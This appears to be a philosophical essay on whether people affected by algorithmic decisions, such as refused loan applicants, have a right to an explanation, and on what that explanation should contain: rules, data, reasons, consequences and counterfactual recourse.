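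### Autonomy and ongoing consent

Some philosophers base the right on autonomy instead. They distinguish practical agency, the ability to act on one's plans and values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand important parts of one's life. Two American cases show the difference.

Catherine Taylor, who lives in Arkansas, lost a job opportunity at the Red Cross because the background-check company ChoicePoint had confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drug charge. At least ten other companies also held false information about her. To protect her practical agency, she needed to know what the reports said, where the error came from and who was using them. She also needed the power to have the error corrected, but ChoicePoint told her it could not alter the sources of its data.

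Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after an accident left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. Her landlord ran a check using a product called CrimSAFE, which reported that Mikhail had a disqualifying criminal record but gave no details of it. He had never been convicted of a crime, but the landlord refused him. By the time Arroyo learned the basis for the refusal, she could no longer do much about it, but on this view she still had a claim to know. Even a kind lie can wrong someone by preventing them from understanding their situation, and withholding important facts can have the same effect. Arroyo needed to know that an automated check led to the refusal and that it had taken no account of her son's condition, though she did not need the technical details.

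The claim based on practical agency applies only if the information would help a person correct or soften the effects of a decision. The claim based on cognitive agency applies whenever the stakes are high, so it covers far more systems and is easier to outweigh. Both claims are stronger when a system is presented as judging people on things they are responsible for, such as a criminal record.

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from informed consent. People consent to a company's use of their data on the basis of an explanation of what the company will do with it. But a machine learning system adapts to new data, and the company may later find new uses for the data it has collected, so no explanation given in advance can be complete. Kim and Routledge argue that by asking for consent anyway, the company, like someone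 making a promise, invites people to trust it with what it cannot yet foresee. Its readiness to explain itself afterwards is evidence that it deserves this trust.

Two rights follow from this. People whom the system has harmed or wronged may demand a remedial explanation of what happened and why. Kim and Routledge discuss a married couple, David and Jamie Hansson, who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. David's credit limit was twenty times Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. A company representative blamed the algorithm. Without a more specific answer, Jamie could not tell what needed correcting or who should correct it. People who have suffered no harm may still ask for an updating explanation of how the company has used their data, because they need to decide whether to keep trusting it.

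Kim and Routledge also show what a company could disclose if its model is a weighted sum, like the bank's formula. A generic explanation lists the inputs with the largest weights. A specific one multiplies each weight by the applicant's own figure and lists the largest results. In the bank's formula, a missed payment has the largest weight, 40. But the refused applicant's debts lowered the score by 90 points and the missed payment by only 40, so reducing debts would help more. The specific explanation is also harder to distort. If the bank recorded debt payments as a fraction of income instead of a percentage, their weight would rise from 3 to 300, which would move them to the top of the generic list without changing anyone's score.

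Kim and Routledge accept that their argument is much weaker where an organisation does not need consent. A defendant does not consent to a risk score, and a person who depends on welfare can hardly refuse to be assessed. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest in those cases. The loan applicant can appeal to both arguments, because they agreed to let the bank use their data but may be unable to do without credit.

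### Whether the right is necessary

*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg consider a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole decision-making system. They conclude that these rights are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from them. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy.

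Audits and appeals can uncover some unjustified decisions. Explanations to individual patients would probably never have revealed the racial bias in the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. But if a bank's file on an applicant contains a stranger's missed payment, the applicant may be the only person who can recognise the mistake. Karlan and Kugelberg acknowledge that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation.

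Even if errors are rare, nobody knows in advance which files contain them, so the affected applicants can find them only if all applicants are allowed to look. This is a good argument for an easily provided right to see one's own data and the rule the bank applied to it, but a much weaker one for a right to a detailed personal explanation of every refusal. The comparison with science policy also does little to weaken Vredenburgh's position, because the right Vredenburgh defends covers opaque institutions whether or not they use computers. Lazar's duty to explain decisions to the public is not an individual right, so it does not depend on the outcome of this dispute.

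In 2026, Cordasco and Véliz attacked the self-advocacy argument more directly, pointing out that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. In what they call open-ended environments, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go, these demands conflict with making accurate decisions. Choosing a research director may be one example, since a committee that had to justify its choice by a published checklist might pass over the best candidate. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to detailed explanations, although legality, fairness or trust sometimes can.

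Their objection is weaker where someone has fixed the criteria in advance. Welfare law defines who is entitled to a benefit, and a lender's points table sets the score for a missed payment. Explaining these rules need not make decisions worse, so the objection does not rule out a right to know them.

### Reasons or outcomes

The philosopher Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that opaque systems can provide the explanations people want. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long history of borrowing. The applicant would have got the loan with such a history, but to judge whether the refusal was fair, one needs to know why the history counts. It may count as evidence that someone uses credit responsibly, or only because it tends to go with wealth, which would entrench inequality. Taylor thinks it makes no sense to ask the software for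 its reasons, any more than it would to ask a cloud why it rained.

Taylor adds that it may be impossible to identify the decisive factors in a complex system's decision. Taylor also argues that a right to explanation would expose banks and other institutions to far more scrutiny than their human actuaries and managers faced. Taylor therefore proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility, people can object to it without knowing how it works.

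Taylor accepts that software may have reasons "by proxy", meaning the reasons of the organisation that uses it, but says that organisations usually keep these secret. This is a weak objection to the right, because the right is partly meant to end that secrecy. The bank can say why it chose its inputs and threshold, even if it has no reason for each weight its model learned. So people can have a right to the reasons for adopting the system and its rules, but not to reasons for every internal step.

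The refused applicant also could not learn from a published table of outcomes whether their file was correct or how to do better next time, even if the table showed that the bank treats different groups equally. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect fairness and autonomy.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, adds that judging by outcomes favours opaque systems less clearly than it seems to. An accurate system can lead to worse decisions if people rely on it badly. Buijsman cites an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. The experiment shows that a system's accuracy alone is a poor guide to the quality of the final decisions,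 though it does not show that explanations would have helped.

Buijsman concludes that people must be able to explain the decision, even if they cannot explain the system. A loan officer might assess the applicant's income and debts independently and use an opaque model only to suggest documents worth checking again. The officer could then explain the refusal without mentioning the model. This version of the right can be met even if complex models always remain opaque, but it rules out letting the model decide and having the officer sign off.

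### A stricter standard for machines

People are often opaque too, and some researchers complain that critics of algorithms apply a double standard. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument. Its supporters cite an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Supporters argue that if society accepts such explanations from people, it should not demand a complete causal account from machines.

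Peters replies that giving reasons often changes what people do next. A loan officer who tells an applicant "I refused you because of the missed payment" is under some pressure to treat the next applicant with a missed payment in the same way. Even if the reason was partly invented, it can become accurate as the officer starts to act on it. A program that generates explanations for a black box doesn't change how the black box processes the next application. Peters claims only that this difference sometimes makes people more transparent than machines.

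The double-standard argument is effective against a right to a machine's complete inner workings, because nobody could meet such a demand for a human official. It does not rule out every demand for explanation. Its supporters generally want explanations of machine decisions to give the kind of practical reasons that people give, which is close to what Vredenburgh asks for. She thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because tools for explaining algorithms make it easier to comply. A deployer could also supply some of the commitment that Peters finds missing. If the bank published its rule and promised to reverse any decision that broke it, its explanation would constrain future decisions even though software does not feel pressure to be consistent.

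### Gaming and trade secrets

Disclosure can help people cheat. An applicant who knows that the bank counts debts might become a safer borrower by paying some off, or might only hide them by moving them into a relative's name. Vredenburgh argues that causal explanations encourage real improvement, because people learn from them what produces good results. A university that knows only that a ranking counts recreational facilities may build a gym that does nothing for its students' welfare. It has better options if it knows what improves their welfare.

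This reply only partly succeeds, because Vredenburgh's right also requires disclosure of the rule, and anyone who knows the rule can look for ways around it. A bank can protect itself by verifying a loan applicant's debts, but publishing the criteria a system uses to select tax returns for investigation might defeat the system's purpose. Kim and Routledge suggest that a trusted third party, such as a government agency, could also hold a right to explanation. In cases like the tax example, access for such a third party may be the only version of the right that avoids this problem, though the taxpayer would still be entitled to reasons for any penalty.

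Trade secrets call for a similar compromise. A short statement of the main factors reveals little about how to build a large neural network, so its owner can hardly claim that disclosure would do intolerable harm. With a simple points table, the rule is most of the product, and a competitor could copy it. Still, SCHUFA published its table, which suggests that at least one credit bureau could tolerate the disclosure. Vredenburgh thinks lawmakers should reconsider how far intellectual property law protects opaque decisions.

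A bank could avoid most of these problems by telling the applicant only what to change, since that would reveal neither its model nor its data. Pamuk warns that such advice can increase an organisation's power over the people it is supposed to help. A child-protection system might tell parents to stop drinking or move house if they want to keep their child. They would have little choice but to obey, even if they could not see how the change would make the child safer, and they would have no way to judge whether the demand was reasonable.

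## Understanding the consequences of a decision

An applicant refused by a bank may accept its reasons and still not know what the refusal means for them. They also need to know how the decision affects them now, which later decisions it will influence, and what they could do to change it.

A refused applicant knows they have no loan, but the refusal letter may leave open whether they can apply again next week or for a smaller amount. Later effects are harder to see. Other lenders may find the application on the applicant's credit file, and the data behind one refusal can lead to others. If only ChoicePoint had corrected its data, Catherine Taylor would still not have been protected, because other companies also held false information about her. SCHUFA's points table does allow a person to predict one later effect, which is that two years after settling a payment disruption, they will still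 have 112 points fewer on that criterion than someone who never had one.

A refusal can also change what the applicant decides to do next. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) mentions "scarred borrowers", who stop applying for credit because they expect banks to refuse them. If an applicant's missed payment will drop off the record in a year, giving up is a mistake, which the bank could have prevented with one sentence explaining when the payment will drop off.

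Knowing why a decision went badly is different from knowing how to get a better one. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) uses the example of Mario, a homeowner whose bank has refused him a loan for renovations. Mario might ask which factors led to the refusal, or how he can improve his chances. He may be unable to change those factors, and the most useful change may be to the loan, such as repaying it over 20 years instead of 10. Such advice goes beyond a decision's effects, which European data protection law calls its "envisaged consequences".

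### Planning around a decision

Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that people need this knowledge to run their own lives. Vaassen defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outputs. Grasping a causal explanation means knowing what caused an output and how a change in the cause would have changed it. This takes less knowledge than Humphreys's definition of transparency requires. A person can know what a volume switch does, for example, without knowing how it works inside.

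Vaassen imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects candidates for every government job. No committee or rival program chooses better candidates. Applicants can demand a review by a different system, the government answers for GOV-1's mistakes, and the public trusts GOV-1. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades, go on an exchange or keep a role in the student union, and can't sensibly weigh a career against family, friends or learning the sitar. Even a fair and accurate system can therefore undermine people's autonomy, their ability to shape their lives through deliberate action.

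The argument overlaps with Vredenburgh's point about planning, but it changes who has the strongest claim to information. Someone GOV-1 has just rejected can no longer choose a different degree, but an eighteen-year-old student can. If autonomy is the reason for explaining decisions, deployers should publish much of the explanation before anyone applies.

Information can be useful even to people who cannot change the outcome. A candidate who learns that they were rejected for weak references can predict that similar employers will reject them too, and can spend their time on something else. But many true causal explanations are useless. It would not help the candidate to hear that node 64879508 in a network activated another node, or that a certain kind of username raises a few applicants' chances by 0.02%. Vaassen wants people to know the patterns that hold across most of the situations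 in which a deployer uses the system.

Vaassen also accepts that other considerations can outweigh autonomy. If GOV-1 favours graduates of expensive private universities, publishing this may mainly help families who can afford the fees. Lara Sánchez (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, likewise accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle, but argues that it can sometimes be justified. The autonomy argument against opacity is strongest where people prepare for years and have only one place to apply, and weaker for a small loan that another bank might grant tomorrow.

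### Counterfactual explanations

Vredenburgh's causal explanations describe what tends to help applicants in general, while a counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for one person to get a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes giving people counterfactual explanations instead of describing how a model works. For example, a bank that refuses someone with an income of £30,000 might add that it would have lent to them if they had earned £45,000. The applicant can use this without understanding the model, which is helpful because even the small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained as a demonstration had 941 weights.

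Ideally, a counterfactual changes a person's data as little as possible. Let x be the applicant's actual data, f the model and y′ the wanted output. The task is to find new data x′ that solve:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the new output is from the wanted one, and d measures how far the new data are from the old. λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the wanted output, and the software raises it until the output is close enough. The model stays fixed throughout.

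The result depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (the typical gap between people's values and the median), and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs of |x − x′| ÷ median absolute deviation

The size of a change can be measured relative to the usual differences between people. Without any such adjustment, the method gave a law student with a grade average of 2.7 a target of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the adjustment, the student's grades could stay the same and only an entrance exam score had to rise.

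The refused loan applicant has a score of 550 and needs 70 more points. Each extra thousand of income adds 2 points, so if nothing else changes, income has to rise by 35 thousand, from 40 to 75 thousand. Each percentage point of income that goes to debt payments lowers the score by 3 points, so if only the debt payments change, they have to fall from 30% of income to about 6.7%. Removing the missed payment adds only 40 points, which is not enough.

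Suppose the median absolute deviation is 10 thousand for income and 8 percentage points for debt. The income change then has a distance of 35 ÷ 10 = 3.5 and the debt change a distance of 23.3 ÷ 8 = 2.9, so the method recommends cutting debt. Now suppose other people's incomes varied more, with a deviation of 15 thousand. The income change would then have a distance of 35 ÷ 15 = 2.3, and the method would recommend earning more, even though the applicant and the bank's formula are the same.

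### From explanation to recourse

The figure of 75 thousand assumes that the debt percentage stays at 30% at a higher income. But the applicant pays 12 thousand a year towards debts, so the percentage falls as income rises. At an income of 60 thousand it is 20%, and the score is 600 + 120 − 60 − 40 = 620. A raise of 20 thousand is therefore enough, and an applicant who thinks they need 35 thousand may give up on a loan they could have got.

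*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) builds this kind of reasoning into the search for recourse, the steps a decision subject can take to obtain a better decision. Causal recourse looks for the easiest action that leads to a better output once its side effects are included. The software first identifies what the action won't change, such as the 12 thousand in debt payments. It then makes the change, here the raise, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

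In their example, a bank lends when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. A person with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. An ordinary counterfactual would require a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings. A salary of $85,000 is then enough, because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

Side effects can also lower the score. If the better-paid job requires a car, and the car loan costs 3 thousand a year, the applicant's debt payments rise to 15 thousand, or 25% of an income of 60 thousand. The score is then 600 + 120 − 75 − 40 = 605, and the bank refuses again. The quality of causal advice therefore depends on how well the bank knows what the action will change in the applicant's life.

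Karimi and colleagues tested their method on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, ordinary counterfactual advice amounted to waiting six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 refused people, ordinary advice required on average 39% more effort than causal advice with one type of model and 65% more with another. These percentages depend on the researchers' own measure of effort and on causal relations they estimated by simple regression, so they don't show how much effort real borrowers would save.

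Karimi and colleagues also distinguish what can change from what a person can change directly. Nobody can change their race. A credit score can change, but only as a result of something else, such as higher savings. Similarly, the applicant in the loan example cannot erase the missed payment but can wait for it to lapse. If it lapses and the applicant meanwhile reduces debt payments from 12 thousand to 8 thousand, or 20% of their present income, the score is 600 + 80 − 60 = 620, and the applicant does not need a raise.

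### Choosing which change to show

Many counterfactuals can fit one refusal, so somebody has to choose which ones the applicant sees. Vaassen points out that the smallest change differs from person to person, because some applicants may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move house. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, which helps if the applicant's best option is among them.

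A true counterfactual can also hide a mistake. In the earlier example, the applicant's file contained a stranger's missed payment. The bank could truthfully say that, with the same debt percentage, an income of 60 thousand instead of 50 would have been enough. The applicant might then spend two years looking for a better job. If the bank had mentioned the missed payment instead, the applicant would have spotted the error immediately. Wachter and colleagues leave causal relations out of their method partly so that people can check their data, since a false entry for one item usually has no effect on the others.

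Some counterfactuals describe impossible changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a model to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, using data known to produce bias against Black students. For one Black student with an exam score of 28, the model would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 and been "white". This is absurd as advice, but it is valuable evidence that the prediction depended on race. A law school that showed students only the changes they could make would hide that evidence. Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

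### Whether the advice stays valid

Recourse takes time, and the advice may no longer work by the time an applicant has followed it. According to *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), advice should still work if the applicant falls slightly short of it or the model changes. An applicant who reaches an income of 59 thousand instead of 60 scores about 617 and is still refused. An applicant who reaches 60 can also be refused if the bank has changed its formula to deduct 3.5 points for each percentage point of debt, which lowers the score from 620 to 610.

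Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often advice still works after the model changes. They generated advice with eight methods on four datasets and tested it against 1,000 altered models per dataset. On a set of breast cancer diagnoses, advice from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked in 96% of cases after small changes to the model's weights, but in 50% after the researchers retrained the model on the same data from a different random starting point. Advice from another method, which had a statistical guarantee against small changes in the weights, worked in 94% of cases after such changes, but in 11% after retraining.

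These failure rates are high given that retraining from a new starting point altered fewer than 5% of the models' predictions on average. A likely reason is that the smallest sufficient change puts a person just over the threshold, where a slight shift is enough to put them back below it. The most reliable method that Kostrzewa and Zięba tested worked in at least 99.4% of cases on every dataset, but its most cautious version always required the largest changes. In the loan example, an applicant who aimed for 65 thousand would score about 625 under the updated formula and get the loan, but would have to find another 5 thousand in income.

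Advice can also fail when people's circumstances change over time, even if the model stays the same. De Toni and colleagues added an artificial trend to loan data while keeping the model fixed. The share of non-causal advice that worked fell from 92% at step 50 of the simulation to 13% at step 100. A method that forecast the trend still worked 72% of the time at step 100, although its results varied widely between runs. These figures are hard to check against real lending because banks rarely share records of people who reapply.

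Advice on how to reverse a refusal can fail because too many people follow it. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) considers loans or university places in limited supply. Suppose a bank can fund 100 loans and exactly 100 applicants score 620 or more. If 30 refused applicants follow the bank's advice and reach 620, at least 30 of the 130 will not get a loan, and the bank will probably raise the threshold. Jabbari proposes that the decision-maker anticipate this by setting higher targets and, in some versions, by choosing which refused applicants to advise. Applicants would waste less effort, but those the bank did not advise would know even less about their prospects. Telling everyone that the threshold moves would respect their autonomy better.

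### A better score or a better borrower

Following advice may raise a person's score without making them more likely to repay a loan or do a job well. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers partly by how often they submit code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Skilled programmers tend to be active there, so the company could advise rejected applicants to submit code more often. But applicants can generate this activity automatically with free tools. If many of them do, activity stops indicating skill, and the company's next model learns to ignore it and again rejects the applicants who followed the advice.

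A degree in software engineering is different, because studying for it makes people better programmers. König and colleagues therefore recommend advising people only to do things that improve their qualifications. They tested this on data about college students, with a model that predicted first-year grades. After they refitted the model to data that included people who had followed the advice, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% among those who had followed ordinary counterfactuals, and by about the same among those who had followed Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse. It did not change among those who had followed advice that improved their qualifications. The researchers had deliberately made superficial changes easier than real ones, so the size of the drop reflects a setting where gaming the model was tempting.

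Even good advice is not generally guaranteed to work once the company trains a new model. König and colleagues construct a case in which most applicants who earn a degree on the company's advice lack another quality that the company cannot observe. As these applicants join the pool, a degree becomes weaker evidence of skill. If they make up just 20% of the next model's training data, the model rejects everyone with their profile, including people who were well qualified all along.

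A deployer could protect people from most of these failures with a promise. The bank could tell the applicant that it will approve the loan if they earn 60 thousand within two years and their debts have not grown, even if its model changes in the meantime. The bank would then take on some of the risk that the applicant now carries alone. It would also have a reason to recommend only changes that make people safer borrowers.

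### Understanding a decision and still being wronged

A person can understand all the consequences of a decision and still have a legitimate complaint about it. The Black law student knows exactly what would have changed the prediction. If a school used that model for admissions, the student could foresee being rejected there and at any other school using it, and apply elsewhere. This knowledge would limit the harm, but the school would still owe the student a justification for counting race, and probably could not give one.

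The applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payment could be in a similar position. Suppose the bank explains that the entry will expire in three years, that other lenders will see it until then, and that an income of 60 thousand would offset it. The applicant can now plan for those three years, but they should not have to, because the payment was never theirs and the bank ought to correct the file.

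## Combining the three into one information requirement

If a stranger's missed payment is wrongly recorded on an applicant's file, the applicant can get it removed only if they know it is there, and they may never find out unless the bank has a duty to tell them. The arguments for a right to know determine who may demand information, from whom, and at what cost. The arguments about justification and consequences determine what the information should be: the rule, the facts the bank applied it to, the reasons for the rule, the decision's consequences, and what could change the result.

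Combined, they give the following information requirement:

If an algorithmic decision seriously affects a person and concerns something they cannot easily do without, the deployer owes that person a true account of the decision, so far as it can provide one at a reasonable cost. The account must cover the rule the deployer applied, the facts it applied the rule to, its actual reasons for having the rule, what follows from the decision, and what could change the result. It must be in a form that the person can use to check the decision, challenge it or plan around it.

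The condition that a decision must concern something people cannot easily do without comes from Vredenburgh's argument in *The Right to Explanation*. A borrower can avoid any particular bank, but few people can buy a home without credit. The words "actual reasons" are a compromise between those who defend justification and those who defend transparency. The bank does not have to trace how its model arrived at every weight, but it cannot offer a good reason that had nothing to do with its choice of rule. A bank with bad reasons can meet the requirement by admitting them. It still fails its separate duty to have a defensible rule, but its customers can now see that it does.

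The last condition, that the person can use the account, excludes much of what organisations might send. Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) call an explanation useful if it enables someone to evaluate a decision and possibly contest it. A patient who asks why a clinician recommends surgery, and receives a technical description of the imaging software, still does not know the reason for the recommendation.

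Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, doubts that refused loan applicants can use even a plain explanation. An applicant who learns that their debts were too high relative to their income cannot tell whether the ratio justified the refusal. Robbins therefore thinks the explanation should go mainly to the person using the system, who has the expertise to judge it. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, replies that applicants may also need background knowledge, but that this does not make the explanation unnecessary. The bank could supply some of that knowledge by stating how often people with similar debts fail to repay. Applicants can also notice without any expertise that the bank has got their income wrong.

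### Removing one part at a time

Suppose the bank gives the applicant with 550 points an excellent justification. It sets out the formula and the data, and explains why people with high debts and a recent missed payment are risky borrowers. The applicant accepts this and applies to five other lenders the same month. That seemed sensible, but it made their position worse, because those lenders treat a burst of applications as a warning sign. The missed payment would also have stopped counting in eight weeks. The applicant could work out from the formula that lower debts would help, so a full statement of the rule conveys some of the consequences, but it does not include when an entry lapses or what other lenders will see.

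Suppose a different bank deducts 40 points from anyone who has no life insurance with its sister company. An applicant who would otherwise score 650 gets 610 and is refused. The bank's letter correctly explains that buying the policy will bring the score back to 650 and secure the loan. This applicant fully understands the consequences and can easily change the result, but has no reason to think that the policy has anything to do with repaying a loan. If the bank had to give its actual reasons, it would have to admit that it wants to sell insurance, and the applicant could take that admission to a regulator.

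In the last case, the bank has a fair rule and a full record of its reasons and the consequences of each refusal, but nobody has a right to this information. The bank sends the record to customers with large deposits and ignores requests from everyone else. If it sent the record to everyone, every applicant would have the information they need today, but the bank could still stop sending it tomorrow. A right to the record would let applicants insist on receiving it, though it would add nothing to what the bank knows or could say.

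### Whether one part is enough

Muralidharan and Savulescu would say that justification already helps people plan, because an applicant can aim to meet the standards a reasonable banker would use. From those standards, the applicant with 550 points might learn what sort of borrower to become, but not to wait eight weeks before applying elsewhere. Their argument also leaves open whether the bank owes the justification to anyone.

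Others would judge systems by their outcomes alone. Buijsman discusses two of them, Alex John London and Maya Krishnan. London argues that choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one harms the patients whose illnesses the explainable system misses. Krishnan argues that people can detect discrimination from the distribution of outcomes without an explanation of the model.

Both arguments are good reasons to publish error rates, but those rates don't help with individual mistakes. Suppose a bank assesses 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and false entries lead it to refuse 50 people in each group who should have got a loan. If it makes no other errors, its decisions are 99% accurate for both sexes, so it would do well in an audit of outcomes. But 100 people have been wrongly refused a loan because of false entries that many of them could have spotted quickly.

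A right to know is also not enough on its own, because people need to know what it entitles them to. Taylor points out that it is meaningful information that an opaque system made a decision, and even a sort of answer to why the decision came out as it did. A bank could satisfy a vague right to an explanation by telling every refused applicant that an opaque system made the decision.

### Related accounts

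*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) comes closest to this combination. It distinguishes three reasons for explaining an opaque model: explanation may be good in itself, enable people to act, or give them a basis for evaluating the decision. Selbst and Barocas doubt that a description of the model is enough for evaluation. People usually judge a rule by whether it makes intuitive sense, but developers often value machine learning because it finds relationships that defy intuition. They argue that one has to ask how the developers built the model to learn why its rules are what they are. This is a good argument for listing the reasons for a rule as a separate item in the requirement.

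Babic and Cohen (2024) also propose three tests that explanations should pass before anyone is morally or legally required to give them. Explanations should guide people's actions and plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, and support moral and legal judgments about it. They argue that the prevailing techniques for explaining models often cannot do these things. This is a much bigger problem for a deployer that relies on such a technique to write its letters than for a bank that records why it chose its inputs and threshold.

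The information requirement combines separate arguments. None of these works uses justification and consequences to determine what an explanation must contain, and then uses a right to determine who must provide it and how much burden they must accept to do so. Philosophers who defend one of the arguments may well reject the combination.

Jongepier and Keymolen offer a more unified account. They base the right to an explanation on deliberative agency, the ability to form judgments and plans on the basis of one's own reasons. They deny that people have a special claim to an explanation because a machine made the decision. People happily let software choose their songs and driving routes, while a patient has good reason to complain if an overworked doctor phones to announce heart surgery without saying why. They compare withholding an explanation to lying, since both take away a person's ability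 to choose what they are doing.

They limit the right with two conditions. First, the missing information must matter to beliefs or goals that are important to the person's life, so the right does not cover a driver who did not hear about a blocked roundabout. Second, someone must be responsible for providing the information, so no one is wronged by what is still unknown about Higgs particles.

If Jongepier and Keymolen are right, the information requirement should apply equally to a bank manager who decides by instinct. This seems correct, and Vredenburgh agrees that the right extends beyond algorithms. But Jongepier and Keymolen are less helpful about what the information should contain. They distinguish explanations that cite causes ("how come?") from those that cite reasons ("what for?"), and they think deliberative agency depends mainly on reasons. This fits the applicant without life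 insurance, but the applicant whose record includes a stranger's missed payment needs the cause, since the bank has good reasons for counting missed payments.

Cheon treats explicability, which covers both how a system works and who answers for it, as a prima facie duty. Such a duty, like a doctor's duty to respect a patient's wishes, holds unless something more important outweighs it. Cheon argues that accuracy can outweigh explicability in medical diagnosis, speed in an emergency, and privacy when a full explanation would reveal sensitive information about a job applicant. Explicability lets the people a decision affects judge whether their trust is warranted, and it lets the people who use the system decide for themselves whether to follow it. Cheon would not demand an explanation of how a safe and effective pill works, but a lending model is different because applicants also expect it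 to be fair, which they can't check if the model is opaque.

The information requirement can give way in the same way, since a right can be real and still be outweighed by a stronger claim. Jongepier and Keymolen add that commercial convenience is usually too weak to outweigh it. Some of Cheon's exceptions are doubtful. Cheon suggests that less explicability may sometimes promote fairness, because simple models can rely on stand-ins for race or gender. That is a reason to choose a better model, but it doesn't justify telling people less about the one in use. Cheon also says that a trade-off is legitimate only if the people it affects accept it, but applicants can hardly agree to give up information unless they have some idea of what it is.

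### Truth, simplicity and length

A true account of a complex model may be too complicated to use, and simplifying it may make it false. Vredenburgh would let a deployer explain a complex model through simpler rules that approximate it. If those rules agree with the model for 95% of refused applicants, 50 out of 1,000 refused applicants would get an explanation that does not fit their own result. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations can be worse than useless, because people change their behaviour and gain nothing from it.

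The bank could find those 50 people by running both the rules and the model on every application and having an officer review each case where the results differ. It would still miss cases where the results match for different reasons, such as when the rules reject someone because of their debts and the model rejects them because of their address. Leaving things out is a safer way to simplify. For the applicant with 550 points, "Your debt payments lowered your score more than anything else" is incomplete but true.

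Even simple statements become a burden if there are enough of them. Vredenburgh thinks it neither realistic nor desirable to expect people to master every institution that affects them, because they have other things to do with their lives. Most people, unlike lawyers, are not paid to learn how institutions work. The bank can use one page to list what an applicant can check or change, and provide the rest, along with a free adviser, to anyone who asks. It should not leave out signs of unfair treatment, such as the effect of race on the law student's predicted grade, just because the applicant can do nothing about them.

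### How much the stakes matter

Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what made it. Robbins would expect a daughter who hits her brother to explain herself, but not one who suddenly starts dancing. Many uses of machine learning, like the dancing, need little explanation. When a bank's software blocks a suspicious card payment, the customer can confirm the payment and carry on, so they need to know little more than how to confirm it.

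An urgent decision can be explained afterwards, even when the stakes are high. Robbins describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognises 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and is about 30 seconds faster. Robbins thinks it should be judged on accuracy alone, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. This assumes that operators stay as alert as before. An explanation during the call would only waste time, but if an operator relies on the software and sends no ambulance, the family should be able to find out why later.

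For serious decisions that people have time to contest, the amount of detail should depend on how much they rely on the institution. Vredenburgh argues that mistakes in loan decisions matter more in a society where poorer people need credit to get an education, so the explanations applicants receive there should be more personal. If the government required banks to use several different scoring models, a bad result from one would do less harm, and a general explanation might be enough.

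Robbins would go further and keep machine learning out of any decision that requires an explanation. The reasoning is that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which factors are acceptable, and anyone who knows this could write those factors into an ordinary program instead. But Robbins overlooks the difference between knowing which factors are acceptable and knowing how much each should count. A bank may be sure that debts are a fair factor without knowing whether to deduct 3 or 3.5 points for each percentage point of debt relative to income. It can let software learn the number from past loans and still explain why debts count.

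### Who needs what

The bank cannot give applicants information it does not have, so the requirement also affects the people behind the decision. In Cheon's account, developers have the most direct duty, because only they can make a model understandable. The managers who order a system must ensure that developers do this, and regulators must ensure it for every morally significant decision. The public's claim rests on Lazar's argument that people must be able to check those who govern them.

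| Role | What they need to know | What they need it for |
|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | The rule, their own data, the reasons for the rule, what follows, and what could change the result | Checking, challenging and planning |
| Operator | What the output means, when it tends to be wrong, and everything the decision subject will be told | Deciding whether to follow the output, and explaining the decision |
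| Deployer | What the system predicts, why it uses these inputs, how well it works for different groups, and when it changes | Choosing the rule and answering for it |
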